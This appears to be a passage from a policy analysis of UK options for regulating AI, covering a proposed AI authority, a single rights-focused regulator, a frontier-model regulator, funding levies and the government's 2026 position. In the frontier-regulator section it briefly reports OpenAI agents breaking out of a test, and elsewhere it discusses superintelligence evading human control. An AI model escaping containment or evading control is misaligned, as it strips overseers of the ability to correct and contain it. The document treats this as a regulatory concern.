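Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had already proposed a small body to look for such gaps. His private member's bill, first introduced in November 2023 and reintroduced in March 2025, would create an AI authority. In the Lords debate *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)*, held after Labour took office, Holmes said he did not want a "behemothic regulator covering all aspects of AI". His authority would look across the existing regulators, assess their competence and identify what none of them covered.

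The EHRC would still enforce equality law under this plan. The authority might find that the EHRC had too few machine learning specialists to do so, and that three other regulators had the same problem and could share a team. In 2024 ministers promised a review of gaps in regulators' powers, which they seem never to have finished, so a permanent body that looks for such gaps would be useful.

A new authority would not necessarily lead to more funding. The EHRC has told ministers several times since 2023 that it is short of staff, and an authority that repeated the warning could get the same response. The bill would be stronger if it required ministers to respond to the authority's findings within a fixed time and explain any refusal to provide money.

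In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Holmes argued that several regulators without AI expertise "in reality look like no competent regulator at all". That is unfair to Ofcom, which has about 60 AI specialists, but more accurate for the EHRC.

The idea of a small central body predates the bill. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life rejected a single AI regulator because it would "inevitably overlap" with existing ones, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*. The committee instead wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise regulators and look for gaps, and it supported the government's plan to establish the centre in law. Ministers never carried out that plan, and they disbanded the centre's advisory board in 2023. An authority created by statute would be harder to close, but the bill is a private member's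 bill that hasn't had government support, and such bills seldom become law without it.

### One regulator for all AI

The human rights committee went much further on 14 September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations in the committee's report. The proposed bill would sort AI systems by risk, with light rules for uses such as shopping or planning a party and stricter ones for systems that could damage people's rights. The most dangerous practices would be illegal, and other high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Parliament would set broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update.

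A single regulator would oversee all this. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it would be the central contact for people with concerns about AI. It would also monitor harms, write the codes and punish companies that broke the rules.

This is the best of the three proposals for someone rejected by a biased hiring tool. The developer would have to check the tool for discrimination before selling it, and might also need the regulator's approval. The employer would have to tell applicants that it was using AI and explain why. Applicants who suspected discrimination would also know where to complain, whereas today they may have to choose between the EHRC, the ICO and a tribunal.

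As well as addressing present harms, the committee wanted to ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including artificial superintelligence that could evade human control. The ban would be hard to apply because somebody would have to judge whether an unreleased model could cause such harm. AISI's researchers can find evidence that a model is dangerous, but a model that passes their tests may still be dangerous in ways they did not think to test.

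Chakrabarti's comparison with medicines has a similar difficulty. A drug company applies to sell a medicine for a stated purpose, and a trial can measure how well it works, but a general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses and its developer may change it every few months. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the committee that the question was whether AI was more like electricity, which governments regulate through its uses, or pharmaceuticals. Prior approval probably suits a hiring tool or a system for assessing benefit claims better than it suits the underlying model.

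A new regulator's work would also overlap with that of existing regulators. In its press release, the committee did not propose abolishing any of them, so the EHRC would presumably keep enforcing the Equality Act. If the new regulator approved a hiring tool that the EHRC later found to be discriminatory, the employer would cite the approval in its defence. Parliament would have to decide which body led such cases and whether approval protected anyone from a claim.

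Breeze wanted any co-ordinating body to delegate to Ofcom in the fields Ofcom knew. He thought some products, such as chatbots that act as companions or therapists, would need more consideration because they cross several fields. A central regulator would be most useful for these products, since today Ofcom, the ICO and a health regulator might each handle only part of a case.

The bill would also give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain has signed but not ratified. Stephenson thought the convention brought existing standards together without creating new regulatory powers, and William Malcolm of the ICO expected no material change to its powers. Ratification alone would therefore change little for someone with a complaint.

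If the regulator employed 100 AI specialists at £100,000 a year and 300 lawyers, investigators and complaints staff at £80,000, it would cost about £44 million a year, with 30% added for overheads. Assessing 1,000 high-risk systems a year at £20,000 each would bring the total to about £64 million, a little less than AISI's budget for 2025–26.

MLex's summary, *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026), describes a similar plan, which the Open Rights Group published on 3 September with the support of three parliamentarians. The proposed watchdog could block the use of an AI system and order audits, including in the public sector. The group wanted it to be independent of government and industry, accountable to Parliament and "adequately funded".

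A new regulator would take years to set up. Ministers published their plans for online safety in April 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the age checks on pornography began in July 2025. On a similar timetable, an AI regulator proposed in 2026 would start enforcing some of its main rules in about 2032. Until then, the EHRC and the ICO would have to deal with biased hiring tools, so they would still need funding even if the government decided to create a new regulator.

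### A regulator for frontier models only

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee started with the developers of the most capable models. It found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and more money for AISI would not close most of them. Developers do not have to report dangerous incidents or prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and nobody in government has the power to halt a release. The committee believes voluntary co-operation cannot guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

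The committee was also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people already have. Checks before release and the power to stop a release are therefore more important for these models.

The committee saw a regulator as one part of a wider plan that included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also wanted better protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management who know what happened in a company's internal tests.

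When OpenAI agents broke out of a test in the summer of 2026, a frontier regulator could have required the company to report the escape and to show that it had improved its containment before offering its next model in Britain. The regulator could not easily have supervised the test itself, because OpenAI's main operations are in the United States. The committee acknowledged that most developers of advanced models are based there or in China, outside British jurisdiction.

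A new regulator would do little directly for a rejected job applicant. It might help the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) by finding that a model behind many hiring tools was biased, but only if Parliament gave it the task of checking models for bias. Otherwise it would probably concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, as AISI has.

There are two good reasons to keep the regulator separate from AISI. Developers show AISI's researchers unreleased models and discuss weaknesses with them, and company lawyers would restrict those conversations if the same researchers could impose a fine. A regulator also has to follow procedures that can withstand a legal challenge, which would slow exploratory research.

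ControlAI, a campaign group, disagrees and wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator that sets and enforces safety standards for frontier models. This would avoid two public bodies competing for the same specialists. The government's earlier plan was more limited. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports suggesting that ministers would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and move AISI out of its department into an arm's-length body. The move would have made AISI independent of ministers, but would not by itself have given it the power to block a model's release.

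A regulator could also order a company to provide access and then ask AISI to run the tests. The regulator would need fewer specialists of its own, and AISI would not decide on penalties. Developers might still be more guarded with AISI's researchers if they knew the results could be used as evidence.

A stand-alone frontier regulator would cost £18 million a year if it employed 60 technical specialists at £150,000 each and 60 lawyers and inspectors at £80,000 each, with 30% added for overheads. If AISI did most of the testing and the regulator employed only 20 specialists, the cost would fall to about £10 million. The higher figure is slightly more than the EHRC's entire budget, although the new regulator would deal with only a handful of companies.

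### Taxes, fees or a levy on developers

Stephenson had **general taxation** in mind when she asked the government to fund regulators. The EHRC would need it under any of these proposals, because some of the worst cases involve police forces, prisons and the benefits system, and charging a public body for its own investigation would only move taxpayers' money between accounts.

Ministers can freeze a regulator's grant, as they did with the EHRC's. Parliament could reduce that risk by taking a larger part in setting the budget. A commission of MPs already examines the National Audit Office's spending plans, and a committee led by the Speaker does the same for the Electoral Commission, because both bodies must be independent of the government. This arrangement would suit an equality regulator that investigates government departments, although MPs could also refuse an increase.

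Charges on regulated firms already fund most of the work of Ofcom, the FCA and the ICO. Prior approval would suit this model well because the regulator could charge each applicant for the cost of handling its application. On the estimate above, the fee would be £20,000 for each high-risk system. That would matter little to a large software company but might matter to a start-up, so the regulator would probably have to offer small firms a discount and recover the difference elsewhere.

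A small charge on many organisations could also fund the EHRC's £2.7 million enforcement unit. If a million of the organisations that pay the ICO's annual fee each paid £3 more, they would raise £3 million a year. Parliament would have to allow the money to go to the EHRC.

**A levy on AI developers** would be one form of the industry levy that the Commons science committee suggested in 2024, as Tech Monitor reported. The committee did not give a rate or estimate how much it would raise.

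Since April 2025, gambling operators in Great Britain have paid a statutory levy that funds treatment through the health service, as well as prevention and research. This sets a precedent for making an industry pay to deal with harm outside its regulator's own work. AI developers could similarly help pay for the EHRC's cases against employers who use their products. This would fit the human rights committee's view that developers pass too much responsibility on to their customers.

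Deciding what to levy is difficult. A levy of 0.1% on Microsoft's £8.4 billion UK turnover would raise £8.4 million, about half of the EHRC's budget, but that turnover includes sales of office software and video games. A levy on AI revenue alone would be fairer but easier to avoid, because companies can add AI to an existing product without pricing the AI separately. Ministers could instead follow the Online Safety Act, under which Ofcom charges only companies whose relevant worldwide revenue is above a threshold.

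If five developers shared the £18 million cost of a frontier regulator, each would pay £3.6 million. That is trivial for companies of their size, but if one left the British market, the other four would have to pay £4.5 million each or the regulator would have to make cuts. A regulator with so few payers would also have a conflict of interest, because its budget would depend on keeping them in the country. Some tax funding would protect it from both problems.

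### Could one body deal with both sets of risks?

The regulator proposed by the human rights committee would cover risks ranging from unfair dismissal to superintelligence. AISI's history suggests that work on some of these risks could crowd out work on others. Its researchers had mostly stopped studying bias even before a minister ruled the topic out. This shift did not require a budget cut, because AISI's managers could choose which studies to run.

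The same thing could happen inside a larger regulator. A director who hears that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon will want to move staff onto it at once. Discrimination by hiring tools rarely creates such an emergency, partly because the victims often do not know that an AI system rejected them. Even if each decision to move staff is reasonable, the equality team could be very small after five years.

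A regulator that has to answer every complaint may instead spend too much of its budget on complaints. At an assumed £500 each, 20,000 complaints a year would cost £10 million, nearly a quarter of the £44 million estimated above. Frontier testing would then be easier to cut than complaint handling, because people rarely complain about testing until something goes wrong.

The EHRC was formed in 2007 from separate commissions for race, sex and disability, and its budget later fell far below the original £70 million. The merger neither caused nor prevented the cuts. Ofcom's separate charges for each industry protect funding better, because its managers cannot spend postal companies' fees on regulating chatbots.

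A single AI regulator could have similar divisions, with one budget for frontier models and another for discrimination, privacy and redress. Parliament could require it to publish what it spent on each and how many investigations it completed. Without a rule like this, it would be hard to tell from the total budget whether people with everyday complaints were getting help.

The best argument for putting testing and investigation in one organisation is that both rely on some of the same evidence. A tester who finds that a model marks down women's CVs could give the result to an investigator in the same organisation. But a legal duty for separate bodies to share such findings would achieve much of the same benefit at far less cost than a merger. On balance, separate budgets seem more important than a single organisation.

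### The AI bill that never came

In the King's Speech of July 2024, Labour said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. In July 2025, Clark, then a junior minister at DSIT, still wrote that the government "will bring forward AI legislation". The emphasis had moved by April 2026, when Narayan, the AI minister, said in a written answer that the government thought the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, and referred to its commitment to improve regulators' capabilities.

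In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

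John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law, Breese reported. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but the law does not forbid training. A restriction on training in Britain also does not protect anyone from a model trained in California and sold in London. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

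On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but warned against relying on law alone. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 the government created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan used the story to argue for expert institutions and then praised AISI. The story better supports funding the EHRC and the ICO, because the factory inspectors enforced the law in ordinary workplaces and AISI has no law to enforce.

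The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November, when ten campaigners and academics, including the directors of Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked for a bill that would ban AI incompatible with human rights and place duties on everyone from developers to users. The bill would also create an independent regulator with enough power and resources to hold them to account, though the signatories did not propose a budget.

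Burnham gave his own view on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of MPs who chair other committees. He had just received *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) from AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he read out passages about companies using AI to build their next models and the danger that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Neither passage was about AISI's powers or budget.

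Burnham then set out four principles:

1. People should keep control of AI at every level and be able to intervene.
2. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
4. AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

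Byrne welcomed these principles and thought they echoed his committee's report. The resemblance is clearest on incident reporting and independent checks. But Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation, and the government's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), called on other countries to unite behind the principle of human control. Burnham did not name a body that would enforce the principles in Britain. They also offer little to people whom an AI system has already treated unfairly.

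Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common standards through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing a dedicated AI law. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, then gave a clearer reason for waiting. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass", as Constantin (2026) reported on 7 December in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*.

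His worry is reasonable, because Britain is a small part of the market for the largest American developers. But holding back from legislation does not guarantee access. AISI lost its early access to those developers' models for 17 days in September 2026 at the White House's request, when Britain had no such law.

The objection also applies much more to some proposals than to others. A developer might delay a British release to avoid a frontier regulator, a levy or a long approval process, but it is very unlikely to do so because the EHRC has hired ten more lawyers and investigators. Ministers also do not need a G20 agreement to pay for those staff.
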